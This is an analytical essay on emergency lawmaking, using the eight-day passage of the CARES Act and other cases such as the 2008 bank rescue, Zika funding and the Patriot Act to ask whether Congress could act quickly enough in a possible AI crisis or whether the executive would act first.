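# The CARES Act and Executive Emergency Action: Can Congress Legislate Fast Enough in an AI Crisis?

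## The emergency of early 2020 and the kinds of law that answered it

President Donald Trump signed the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act, or CARES Act, into law on March 27, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It sent cash to most households, raised unemployment benefits, lent money to businesses and helped cover hospitals' losses. Fortune (2020) put its headline cost at $2.2 trillion on the day of the signing, which made it the largest US economic relief package up to then. Congress passed it eight days after the first draft appeared. Later that year, the two parties could not agree on another relief bill for months, and the president and federal agencies acted on their own authority. The best-known result was an eviction ban issued by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The Supreme Court eventually ended the ban.

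Alarm about artificial intelligence is widespread in the United States in 2026, and the federal government has so far responded mostly with executive action and voluntary agreements with companies. If an AI system caused a disaster, Congress would have to choose, as it did in 2020, between writing a law very quickly and leaving the president to act alone. The pandemic is a useful test of that choice because Congress and the executive branch both responded quickly to the same danger, within weeks of each other.

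### From the first case to three relief laws

Federal health officials had some warning. On January 8, 2020, the CDC alerted doctors to watch for patients with respiratory symptoms who had traveled to Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. On January 21 it announced the first confirmed American case, a patient in Washington State who had returned from Wuhan six days earlier. The announcement, *First Travel-related Case of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Detected in United States* (2020), still described the risk to the American public as low.

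That view changed before the month ended, at least on paper. The White House formed a task force on January 29, and the first person-to-person transmission inside the country came the next day, according to a timeline in *Overview of U.S. Domestic Response to the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. On January 31, Alex Azar, the secretary of health and human services, declared a public health emergency, retroactive to January 27 (Department of Health and Human Services, 2020). But the administration did not ask Congress for money until February 24, more than three weeks later, when it requested $2.5 billion.

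Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, two days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. His proclamation, which the Federal Register (2020) printed the following week, listed 1,645 infected people in 47 states. The same day, he declared an emergency under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief statute, for every state and territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* notes that no president appears to have used both kinds of declaration nationwide for one threat before.

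Congress passed three relief laws that month. The dates and votes below come from *Tallying Federal Funding for COVID-19* (Painter, 2021), and the costs come from *The Budgetary Effects of Laws Enacted in Response to the 2020 Coronavirus* (Congressional Budget Office, 2020).

| Law | First text | House vote | Senate vote | Signed | Added to deficits, 2020–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act | March 4 | 415–2, March 4 | 96–1, March 5 | March 6 | $8 billion |
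| Families First Coronavirus Response Act | March 11 | 363–40, March 14 | 90–8, March 18 | March 18 | $192 billion |
| CARES Act | March 19 | Voice vote, March 27 | 96–0, March 25 | March 27 | $1,721 billion |

The CARES Act figure is lower than the $2.2 trillion headline mainly because the headline includes loans at face value, while the budget office counted only what it expected the government to lose on them.

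The Preparedness Act was a conventional spending bill. It gave $3 billion to a federal health emergency fund, partly for vaccines and treatments, and $2 billion to the CDC for tracking and controlling infection. Families First was more ambitious. It made tests free to patients, expanded food aid and required most employers with fewer than 500 workers to provide paid sick leave, with tax credits to cover the cost. It also met more difficulty in Congress. The House passed it on March 14 and had to correct it on March 16. EY's *Senate approves second coronavirus bill, sends to President* (2020) reported that Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky then held out for a vote on an amendment. The Senate agreed to amendment votes before it passed the bill.

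The last of the laws was signed 21 days after the first and cost more than two hundred times as much. In early March Congress was paying for a public health response, but by the end of the month it was trying to support an economy that had largely closed.

### Four instruments

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each chamber pass over a veto. Within the limits of the Constitution, it can appropriate money, create agencies, define crimes, and impose duties on anyone in the country. Repealing it takes another statute, though a court can strike it down as unconstitutional. Congress often adds a sunset, a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. The sick-leave duty in Families First, for example, expired on December 31, 2020. The Preparedness Act went from introduction to signature in two days, but most bills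 never become law.

An executive order needs only the president's signature. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes the customary process, in which an agency or the White House writes a draft, the president's budget office circulates it for comment, and Justice Department lawyers check its legality before the president signs. The wording commonly goes through at least three drafts. But this procedure comes from an executive order that John F. Kennedy issued in 1962, and a president who skips it faces no legal penalty, so in a crisis the process can take an afternoon. Memoranda and proclamations differ from executive orders in little more than their titles. All three can direct federal officials, but they bind private people only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power.

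Executive orders are also easy to reverse. The president who signed one can withdraw it, as can any successor, and courts can block it. Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on a power Congress delegated, but only by passing a new statute, which the president can veto. The National Emergencies Act, the law behind Trump's proclamation, likewise requires Congress to enact a joint resolution to end an emergency the president wants to keep.

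Congress can also validate a legally doubtful order. In 1923 President Harding set aside an oil reserve in Alaska, including land under water that he may have had no authority to reserve. Richards recounts that the Supreme Court later held that Congress had ratified the order when it made Alaska a state. A president can therefore act first and get legal authority later, if Congress is willing.

Agencies have powers that Congress gave them in older statutes, often with emergencies in mind. On February 4, 2020, two weeks after the first American case, Azar declared that circumstances justified the emergency use of coronavirus tests. The Department of Health and Human Services' notice, *Determination of Public Health Emergency* (2020), allowed the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, to authorize tests that had not gone through ordinary approval. Azar could act that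 quickly because Congress had foreseen the need and granted the power years before. Such an order applies only to the people and conduct that the older statute covers. The agency can withdraw it, a court can set it aside, and Congress can override it with a new law.

The remaining instrument is the voluntary accord, an agreement between government and companies that carries no legal penalty for breach. Any official with enough standing to bring executives to a meeting can negotiate one, as quickly as the parties can agree on the wording. It covers only the companies that sign, and any of them can withdraw. The government needs no legal power over what it is asking for, which makes an accord convenient but also weak against a company that refuses.

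### What only Congress can do

The president runs the executive branch, but Congress decides what that branch may do and how much it may spend. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law that permits the spending. Trump's national emergency proclamation let the health secretary waive certain rules of Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs, but it applied only "subject to the availability of appropriations." A declaration under the National Emergencies Act brings no dedicated funding. The Stafford Act declaration provided money from a disaster fund that Congress had already filled. Neither declaration could have sent $1,200 to each qualifying adult or added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, as the CARES Act did.

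New powers over private conduct work the same way. The classic case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress alone "in both good and bad times." Courts still use the scale Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and lowest when the act goes against what Congress has decided. Truman's power was at its lowest because Congress had considered seizure as a way to settle labor disputes and chosen other methods.

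The harder disputes are about what an old statute authorizes. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court is more suspicious when officials find a sweeping new power in a decades-old law. The doctrine helped defeat an attempt to cancel student loans under a statute that let the government "waive or modify" loan rules.

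It is unclear how much weight the major questions doctrine now carries. In February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts invoked the doctrine and wrote, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes," as quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026). But only two justices joined that part of his opinion. Three others in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of "regulate" was enough to decide the case, and the three dissenters thought the statute clearly authorized tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*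 (2026) concludes that the doctrine looks more tenuous than before.

That should give little comfort to a president planning emergency action, since the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs anyway. But the timing is more encouraging, because an executive measure on weak legal ground can still do a great deal before a court stops it. Trump announced the first of the tariffs on February 1, 2025, and lower courts that found them unlawful let them continue during the appeals. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, a little over a year later, the government had collected more than $200 billion.

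### Three lags

How fast was Congress in 2020? The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts.

| Starting point | Date in 2020 | Days until Trump signed the CARES Act |
|---|---|---|
| CDC alert to doctors | January 8 | 79 |
| First reported US case | January 21 | 66 |
| Public health emergency | January 31 | 56 |
| World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic | March 11 | 16 |
| National emergency | March 13 | 14 |
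| First draft of the Act | March 19 | 8 |

These numbers combine three kinds of delay. Recognition lag runs from the start of a danger until those in power generally agree that it is an emergency. Legislative lag runs from that agreement to the signing of a law. Implementation lag runs from the signing until the law changes what people or firms do or receive.

If we date the start of the danger to the first reported case and agreement to the declaration of a national emergency, the CARES Act had a recognition lag of 52 days and a legislative lag of 14, which add up to the 66 days in the table. Nearly four-fifths of the delay came before the declaration, while it was still unclear how bad the outbreak would be.

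The date of recognition is open to argument. Azar declared a public health emergency on January 31, and if that counts, the legislative lag was 56 days and Congress looks slow. Counting from March 4, when the House voted 415–2 for emergency money, the lag was 23 days. March 13 is a better marker for the CARES Act because the earlier proposals were so much smaller. The administration had asked for $2.5 billion and Congress gave it $8 billion, so they had not yet agreed that they faced a $2 trillion problem. That agreement built up over several weeks, though, and no single day captures it.

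The eight-day figure covers only the time from a published text to a signature. It is useful for measuring how quickly Congress can bargain and vote, but misleading as a measure of how long the country waited. Implementation lag has no single value for a law with so many programs. Even a plain legal duty can take time to come into effect. In Families First, for example, Congress allowed up to 15 days before employers had to offer the new sick leave.

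An AI crisis might have a far longer recognition lag than the pandemic did, or almost none, depending on whether the harm built up slowly or arrived in one visible disaster. Procedural rules can do little to help Congress respond to a danger that most of its members do not yet believe in. The record of 2020 can help show whether a legislature can act in time once nearly everyone in power agrees that there is an emergency, and whether its law is worth waiting for when the president could sign an order the same afternoon.

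## How long Congress takes in an emergency, and whether the executive should act first

The first decision in an emergency is whether to wait for a new statute or act under an old one. In the fall of 2008 the US government did both within three weeks. On September 16 the Federal Reserve, the central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, the country's largest insurance company, which was about to collapse. The Fed ordinarily lends to banks, but a Depression-era law let it lend to other businesses in an emergency. Days later the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the wider financial system. Congress passed the law in early October, after the House had rejected the plan once.

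### The argument that legislatures come too late

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule compared the 2008 financial crisis with the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. They concluded that in a serious crisis the executive will act first, whatever constitutional theory requires, and Congress will then give it most of the power it wants.

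Posner and Vermeule took the core of this argument from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s who thought parliamentary debate had become a sham. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended its rule, so he is an uncomfortable authority on executive power. Posner and Vermeule leave most of his philosophy aside but keep the practical claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis because they make general rules from past experience while events keep changing.

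On this account, legislators have little reason to prepare before a crisis, because the danger is uncertain, no bloc of members gains much by pushing a bill about it, and other business crowds the calendar. Once the crisis begins, they have a motive to act, but two chambers with hundreds of members and a committee system cannot manage events day by day. So the executive responds, and since no law was written for the specific danger, officials stretch existing ones. Franklin Roosevelt closed the nation's banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. After September 11, the Bush administration went after al Qaeda's funds partly under a 1977 statute that Congress had meant to limit presidential power. Trump later used the same statute for tariffs.

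Congress gets involved next, when the executive asks for new powers. Posner and Vermeule describe a pattern in which Congress grants most, but not all, of what the executive requests. In 2001 the White House wanted authority to use force against terrorism in general, but Congress authorized it only against those connected with the September 11 attacks. Republican civil libertarians in the House trimmed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, and gave it an expiry date. In 2008 the Treasury's draft bill would have barred any court from reviewing how it spent the $700 billion. The final law allowed some review, released the money in stages and set up oversight bodies.

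They argue that the outcome of these bargains depends on which side is more impatient, not on haste alone, and that a president who expects the blame for a disaster may give ground even in talks that last only a few days. Each time, Congress pushed back substantially on what the president had requested, but the president still gained a great deal compared with the law before the crisis. Posner and Vermeule give more weight to those gains and conclude that legislators had no real choice.

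That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The House rejected the bailout bill on September 29, 2008. It reversed itself four days later, after stocks had plunged, and Posner and Vermeule can fairly point to the pressure on its members. One Republican said his colleagues most wanted the bill to pass while they voted against it. But if Congress had no choice whether it votes yes at once or votes no and then reverses itself, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. A better test would be an emergency in which Congress held out for months, as it did in 2016 over the Zika virus.

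The CARES Act only partly fits the theory. It gave the Treasury about $454 billion to support lending by the Federal Reserve, with wide discretion over how to use it. But Congress set the size of the household payments and the extra unemployment benefits, and left officials little to decide except how to deliver them.

### What waiting can buy

Posner and Vermeule argue against what they call the Madisonian view, after James Madison, who expected the Senate to slow hasty legislation. Its supporters hold that even in a crisis, the executive needs clear authorization from Congress, given after public debate. When immediate action is literally necessary, they allow the president to act until Congress can meet, but he must then ask it to ratify anything unlawful he did in the meantime.

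Posner and Vermeule's own account of 2008 provides some of the best evidence for deliberation. The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. Congress added powers that, by their telling, the administration had not requested and perhaps did not want, including the power to buy shares in struggling firms. After the law passed, the Treasury instead put money directly into banks by buying their shares. Two weeks of argument, including a failed vote, had produced a more useful law than the one the experts first proposed. This is only one case, and Congress also added many unrelated tax breaks, but it counts against the idea that legislators in a crisis can make only minor changes to what the executive proposes.

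A statute also supplies money, which no order can create, and firmer legal ground. The AIG loan shows the legal risk the executive takes when it acts without a new statute. The old law allowed loans, but Posner and Vermeule thought the deal was in substance a purchase, since the government ended up with rights to 79.9 percent of the stock. They suggested that a court might uphold it anyway under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, and Menon (2026) notes in *Clarity Before Crisis* that judges now resolve such ambiguities themselves. Officials who stretch an old statute therefore have less protection than they had in 2008, which makes Posner and Vermeule's first stage riskier than it was when they described it.

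### When the executive does too little

The case for letting the executive act first assumes that the executive wants to act. In *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*, Pozen and Scheppele (2020) examine cases in which a national leader faces a real threat and does far too little, with special reference to COVID-19. They call this executive underreach and acknowledge that using the term requires a judgment about how much action would have been enough. They do not apply it to Sweden, which declined to lock down, because Swedish health authorities took many other measures, explained them in public and worked within constitutional limits. They treat the country as an outlier acting in good faith.

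Delay of this kind can do great harm when a danger is growing exponentially. Pozen and Scheppele cite a model by Sen Pei and colleagues, who estimated that 54 percent of the COVID-19 deaths reported in the United States by May 3, 2020, could have been avoided if distancing and other controls had begun one week earlier. The president was not responsible for all of that delay, since governors issued most of the stay-at-home orders.

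Underreach is also harder to correct than overreach. A judge can block an unlawful order within days, but American courts rarely force an agency to use a power it has not used. Congress has better tools, since it can appropriate more than the president requests, as it did in early March 2020, and can write laws that require the executive to act instead of leaving it discretion. Posner and Vermeule expected presidents to be more impatient than legislators because voters hold presidents responsible for disasters. That seems right for an attack everyone has seen on television, but a president who has assured the public that a slow-moving danger is under control may have good political reasons to wait.

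Evidence from other countries also counts against the Schmittian view that executives inevitably take over in an emergency. *The Bound Executive* (2021), by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, tested that view against national responses to the pandemic. Pozen and Scheppele cite an early version of the research, in which 58 percent of the countries surveyed had relied on legislation and 36 percent had declared a state of emergency. In many countries, legislatures and especially courts continued to supervise the executive. These percentages do not show how fast the legislation passed, or whether it only confirmed what ministers were already doing, as Posner and Vermeule would predict.

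### Seven laws and how long they took

The table shows how long legislatures took to act on each danger, counted in days from an event that made the danger plain to the day the law was signed.

| Law | Starting event | Signed | Days | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | September 11 attacks, 2001 | September 18, 2001 | 7 | Empowered the president to use force |
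| Coronavirus Act 2020 (Britain) | World Health Organization calls COVID-19 a pandemic, March 11, 2020 | March 25, 2020 | 14 | Gave ministers and officials emergency powers |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (bank rescue) | Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 18 | Provided up to $700 billion |
| Patriot Act | September 11 attacks, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 45 | Widened surveillance and police powers |
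| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron bankruptcy, December 2, 2001 | July 30, 2002 | 240 | Regulated auditors and company accounts |
| Zika funding | World Health Organization declares an emergency, February 1, 2016 | September 29, 2016 | 241 | Provided $1.1 billion |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | July 21, 2010 | 674 | Regulated banks and financial markets |

The CARES Act was also fast, taking 16 days from the same starting event as the British law. Congress can authorize a war in a week, so it is not slow in any ordinary sense. But whether it acts too late depends on the danger. AIG needed cash within hours, so seven days would have been far too long.

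The bank rescue would have passed even faster if the House had not rejected the first bill, 228–205. Leaders of both parties had backed it, but only about a third of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats voted for it. The Senate passed a version with added provisions to win votes on October 1, and the House accepted it two days later. The defeat delayed the rescue by four days, which was serious in a financial panic but short by the standards of legislation.

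Britain's law took six days from introduction to royal assent, and the House of Commons passed it without a recorded vote. The government had a large majority, so this is weak evidence of how fast a divided Congress could move. Ministers issued the rules for England's first national lockdown a day after the new Act became law, but they did so under a public health statute from 1984, which they found more convenient than the purpose-built Act.

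Congress's response to Zika is hard to explain under almost every theory of how fast it acts. The virus can cause severe brain defects in babies, the sum was small, and both parties said they wanted to pay for a response. President Barack Obama formally asked for about $1.9 billion in February. Republicans told the administration to spend leftover Ebola money first, and in April it shifted $589 million, mostly from those funds. In June, Senate Democrats blocked a bill partly because it kept money from a Planned Parenthood affiliate in Puerto Rico. Members could hold out because the harm was spread over months and few voters on the mainland had yet seen it. Congress finally attached $1.1 billion to a stopgap budget two days before the government's money ran out, and that deadline probably did as much as the disease to produce a vote.

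Some of the numbers depend heavily on the starting event. Sarbanes-Oxley took 240 days from the bankruptcy of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, but only 35 days from when WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted to a larger accounting fraud in June 2002. A Senate committee had approved a bill a week before WorldCom's announcement, so Congress already had a text ready.

### Spending, empowering and restricting

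The four fastest laws in the table gave the government money or power. The two that mainly restricted private industry took about eight months and 22 months. The bank rescue and Dodd-Frank are the most useful comparison because both responded to the same crash. Congress authorized $700 billion for the financial industry in 18 days and took another 21 months to agree on rules for it.

There are good reasons to expect Congress to approve spending faster than new rules. Spending has many beneficiaries, and its costs fall on future taxpayers, who have no part in the debate. A new rule has identifiable losers, who usually have lobbyists and gain from every month of delay. Rules also take longer to write. A spending bill can set a sum and leave the details to an official, but a bill on derivatives trading has to specify which trades it covers. And once a rescue has calmed the markets, the fear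 that pushed legislators to act fades. Dodd-Frank is an imperfect test of these explanations because the country elected a new president and Congress between the rescue and the law's passage, and the new administration published its plan only in June 2009.

Zika shows that money alone does not guarantee that a bill passes quickly. Restrictions can also pass quickly when Congress pays for them or attaches them to something the industry wants. The bank rescue limited executive pay at firms that took the money. The sick-leave duty in Families First became law seven days after the bill's first text appeared, but Congress covered employers' costs and exempted the largest companies. An AI bill that funded repairs or gave agencies new powers would be more like the bank rescue, while one that imposed duties on developers without covering their costs would be more like Dodd-Frank and would be unlikely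 to pass as fast as the CARES Act.

Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and these seven are a biased sample because Congress passed a law in all of them. A list of famous emergency statutes leaves out the emergencies after which Congress passed nothing. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, an expansion of background checks for gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed. In March 2022 the White House asked for $22.5 billion more for COVID-19, and Congress never approved it. A fair estimate of Congress's speed would start with a list of dangers, chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes, and count the ones that produced no law. Posner and Vermeule's study has the same weakness, because Congress delegated power in both of the crises they picked.

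### How the public and legislators respond when an executive goes first

A president deciding whether to wait for Congress might worry that acting alone would cause a public backlash. Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, tested this with a survey of more than 8,000 American adults on March 30, 2020, three days after Trump signed the CARES Act. They asked about 11 policies then under discussion, including detaining infected people, restricting travel between states, and delaying the presidential election. They randomly assigned respondents to read either that "President Trump signed an executive order" or that Trump and Republicans in Congress had passed a law, so any difference in support would come from how the policy was made rather than from the policy itself.

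There was almost no difference in support. Eight of the policies were slightly more popular as orders and three were slightly less popular, and only two of the gaps were statistically significant. The largest was 5 percentage points, in favor of an order for the government to take over production of medical supplies, which leaders of both parties were urging the president to do at the time. People in places with more cases or deaths were no more willing to accept action by the president alone. Party mattered far more, with Republicans roughly twice as likely as Democrats to support suspending Congress, censoring the media or delaying the election, however the question said the policy would be enacted.

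Earlier studies, in calmer times, had found that presidents usually lose public support when they act alone. The crisis may have removed that penalty, but Lowande and Rogowski surveyed people only during the pandemic, so they could not measure the change directly. They also named Trump in both versions and credited the law only to him and Republicans in Congress, so that neither version would suggest Democratic support. They therefore compared an order with a one-party law, and a bipartisan law like the one Trump had just signed might well have done better. They also caution that the election year and Trump's distinctive leadership style may limit how far the result applies elsewhere. The safest reading is that a president should not expect acting alone in a crisis to raise or lower public support, and should decide on other grounds.

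Legislators may be less forgiving. *Executive-Legislative Policymaking Under Crisis* (Birkhead, Harden and Windett, 2023) covers the 50 states, where governors issued most of the pandemic restrictions. It combines 15 choices, such as how long a governor closed bars or required masks, into one strictness score. It also tracks bills from 2020 to 2022 meant to change those policies, add oversight or limit the governor's emergency powers.

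Most governors acted within days of each other, and they seem to have taken their legislatures into account. Governors facing more conservative legislatures issued milder orders, even after the researchers controlled for the governor's own party and the state's health risks. The legislatures acted months or years later. Members introduced bills in response in every state except Iowa, but only 24 states passed one.

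Party was the main influence on how legislatures responded to governors' orders, though Birkhead and his co-authors had expected them to correct the orders that strayed furthest from what most members wanted. Under a Democratic governor, a Republican legislature was 40 to 80 percentage points more likely to pass a pandemic bill than a Democratic one. By the time legislatures responded, opinion had polarized and vaccines had arrived, so members were no longer dealing with the problem the governors had faced. Wyoming, for instance, passed a law in 2021 that set a ten-day limit on orders restricting the movements of people not under quarantine.

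These results are less precise than they appear, because governors issued specific orders while legislatures passed broad bills. The researchers had to judge what each bill meant for each policy, and they counted a legislature's silence as acceptance. Many state legislatures also meet for only part of the year, which explains some of the delay and does not apply to Congress. Even so, the study suggests that whoever acts first sets the starting point for a long time. In about half the states, no law changed the governor's choices. A president who acts first is likely to gain the same advantage and face the same risk that a hostile legislature later takes away more than the original order.

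### Should emergencies be an exception?

The Supreme Court is the other obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, it blocked the CDC's eviction ban and a federal rule that would have required workers at larger companies to be vaccinated or take weekly tests. Critics of those decisions say the doctrine requires clear instructions from Congress, which no Congress can give for a danger it has not imagined. Le's 2024 article *Major Questions in Crisis Governance*, which draws on Posner and Vermeule, proposes a different test for emergency rules. A court would ask whether the statute gives the agency emergency powers, whether the rule is temporary, and whether the subject is within the agency's expertise. It would also consider "plebiscitary legitimacy," meaning the authority a president gains from the voters. An agency that did well on these questions could act on a major matter without specific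 permission from Congress.

Hager (2025) takes a simpler approach and would exempt certain emergency actions from the doctrine. Hager argues that Congress wrote many emergency statutes to be flexible, so judges defeat its purpose when they insist on precise wording. Shugerman (2025) would have courts examine a statute's purpose closely and give less weight to the agency's own view. Courts could then uphold good-faith measures that serve that purpose and strike down abuses.

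The most serious objection is that an exception for emergencies rewards presidents for declaring them. In the vaccine case, as Le recounts, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that if the Court enforced the separation of powers only in calm times, "declarations of emergencies would never end." The tariffs of 2025 lend some support to that warning. Trump had declared an emergency over trade deficits that had lasted for decades. According to the lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent in less than a week, and to 125 percent the next day. The Regulatory Review article on the case argues that he was in practice using the tariffs to press other countries on foreign policy. Shugerman's approach is meant to catch this kind of pretext. It would require judges to decide, during a crisis, whether a president's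 stated reasons are the real ones.

Le's test has a different problem. Voter approval is easiest to show for a policy the president campaigned on, and usually no candidate has campaigned on how to respond to a sudden disaster.

An exception might also change less than its supporters hope. Three of the justices who ruled against the tariffs did so without relying on the major questions doctrine, so they would presumably have voted the same way if the Court had exempted emergencies from it. The exception would help an agency only if its statute can reasonably be read to cover what the agency did. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues have rejected the exception outright and no majority has adopted it, so a careful official should plan as if it did not exist.

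Menon, writing about financial regulation, would give Congress the responsibility instead. Judges work slowly, after the fact and with limited expertise, so he wants statutes to define in advance what counts as an emergency, which tools an agency may use, how long it may use them and what it must disclose. Such a law would satisfy the major questions doctrine and let the executive act the same day. But as Posner and Vermeule pointed out, legislators have little incentive to write one before the danger arrives. They sometimes do so anyway. In February 2020, the health secretary sped up coronavirus tests under a power Congress had enacted years earlier.

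### Tests for deciding whether to wait

The first thing to estimate is how soon the harm will become irreversible. Judging by the record above, Congress can pass a law in about a week at best. Two or three weeks is realistic for money or new government powers once leaders agree, and a law that restricts an industry may take a year or more. If the harm will become irreversible before Congress can pass the law needed, the executive has to act or accept the harm.

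Menon's criteria are a good checklist for deciding what an old statute permits. A law is safe to use if it describes this kind of emergency and names this kind of remedy. If the government's lawyers are relying on a general word such as "regulate," the measure may work for months before a court strikes it down. How easily the measure can then be undone matters a great deal. The government can lift a travel restriction overnight, but it cannot easily return tariff money to everyone who ended up paying it.

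Some remedies need Congress no matter how urgent they are. If the response requires new money, or a lasting duty on companies that will fight it in court, an order from the executive branch can only be a temporary measure until Congress legislates. If the president does not want to act, Congress should start legislating without waiting for a request.

In many emergencies the best course is for the executive to issue a narrow order that expires in weeks and send Congress a bill the same day. The order can relieve the pressure on Congress to pass the bill. That may have happened in 2016, when the administration shifted Ebola money to the Zika response and Congress took almost six more months to fund it. A short expiry date helps keep the pressure on. In 1933 Roosevelt closed the banks for four days starting March 6, on the doubtful authority of a wartime statute. He called Congress into special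 session for March 9, and by that evening it had approved the closure and given him new powers to reopen the banks.

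## How the CARES Act passed in eight days, and why agreement then stopped

The CARES Act began as a Republican draft that Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, the Senate majority leader, introduced on Thursday, March 19, 2020, the day after Trump signed Families First. *U.S. Senate will seek deal on $1 trillion coronavirus economic aid package* (Cowan and Morgan, 2020) put its size at more than $1 trillion. McConnell needed Democratic votes to pass it, because Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, seven short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and Democrats controlled the House.

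McConnell wanted to move first on the much larger third bill so that talks would start from a Republican text, and the negotiations over Families First had given him reason to. During those negotiations, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi threatened to pass a bill with Democratic votes alone and leave the Senate to explain why it would not accept it, according to *The Congressional Process and Disaster Response* (Super, 2020). To save time, she then agreed on a smaller version with Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin. McConnell let Mnuchin bargain for Senate Republicans as well, and told those who disliked the result to "gag and vote for it," according to *Congress moved quickly on the massive emergency spending bill* (Good Authority, 2020).

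### From $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion

McConnell's draft proposed payments to households, loans to small businesses, loans to badly hit industries, and support for health care. According to the official transcript of that day's debate, the Congressional Record's *Providing Emergency Assistance and Health Care Response for Individuals, Families, and Businesses* (2020), he named Republican negotiators and invited their Democratic counterparts to join them the next day. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader, answered with his own plan. He wanted far more money for hospitals, unemployment benefits that replaced a worker's full pay, wider paid leave, and strict conditions on aid to large companies. He also wanted small-business loans that would be forgivable if owners rehired their workers, which was close to what Republicans had in mind. Schumer complained that he had not yet seen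 McConnell's text.

On Friday, March 20, McConnell set a timetable for senators to agree on the main points by that night, draft the text on Saturday and pass the bill on Monday, according to the Congressional Record. Small bipartisan groups worked on separate parts at the same time. The small-business group had two Republicans, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins, and two Democrats, Ben Cardin and Jeanne Shaheen. Rubio said a handful of their staff had worked for 72 hours almost without a break, staying until about four in the morning three nights in a row. The group produced a $350 billion program.

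Rubio's speech appears in the Congressional Record under *Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019* (2020), the title of an older bill the Senate was using to carry the new text. He also warned that any deal depended on seeing it in writing, and that a provision one group had settled could affect what another group was still negotiating.

Early on Sunday McConnell presented a full draft. Schumer called it a "highly partisan bill written exclusively by Republicans," while Republicans insisted that it came out of bipartisan talks. Both descriptions were partly true. The draft already included an extra $600 a week for the unemployed, which Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, said had come from the Democrats. Another Republican senator, James Lankford, said on Monday, in the Congressional Record, that the bill contained 28 items from a ten-page list Schumer had released a week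 earlier. But the working groups had not settled the most divisive questions. Democrats objected above all to a $500 billion fund for lending to companies, which Mnuchin would have controlled with little disclosure. They also wanted more money for hospitals and state governments, and they wanted the unemployment benefits to last longer than three months.

Democrats blocked the draft on Sunday evening and again on Monday. Republicans accused them of using the emergency to pursue unrelated aims. Lankford listed demands for solar energy grants, a $15 minimum wage at companies that took loans, and $600 million for the national arts and humanities endowments. Pelosi released a House bill of about $2.5 trillion. Mnuchin went back and forth between the Senate leaders' offices until they reached an agreement early on Wednesday, March 25. The Week reported that Pelosi at first declined to endorse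 the agreement.

On Monday, John Thune, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had read out the main amounts in the draft. The table compares his figures, from the Congressional Record, with those in the final law, rounded to the nearest $10 billion. It leaves out the business tax cuts, which were in both versions.

| Part of the bill | Draft of March 23 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to households | $300 billion | $290 billion |
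| Unemployment benefits | $250 billion | $270 billion |
| Forgivable small-business loans | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| Lending to larger companies and through the Federal Reserve | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Hospitals, federal agencies and other spending | $242 billion | $330 billion |
| General relief fund for state, local and tribal governments | Not listed | $150 billion |

Almost all the money added to the bill after Monday went to health care and to state and local governments, as Democrats had demanded. They also got a fourth month of extra unemployment benefits, and limits on share buybacks by companies that borrowed from the fund. To oversee the lending, Congress created a special inspector general and a commission appointed by congressional leaders.

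Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, call the Act "a gigantic logroll," meaning that each party voted for the other's priorities in return for its own, and they explain the doubling in size that way. Their explanation is broadly right, but most of the growth came before the leaders' final bargain. By Monday afternoon, senators were already describing the bill as costing between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion. Some of the growth was also not a concession to Democrats. McConnell's first draft offered $208 billion in loans to airlines and other industries, and the fund grew to $500 billion mainly because it came to include money to support lending by the Federal Reserve.

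### Using programs that already existed

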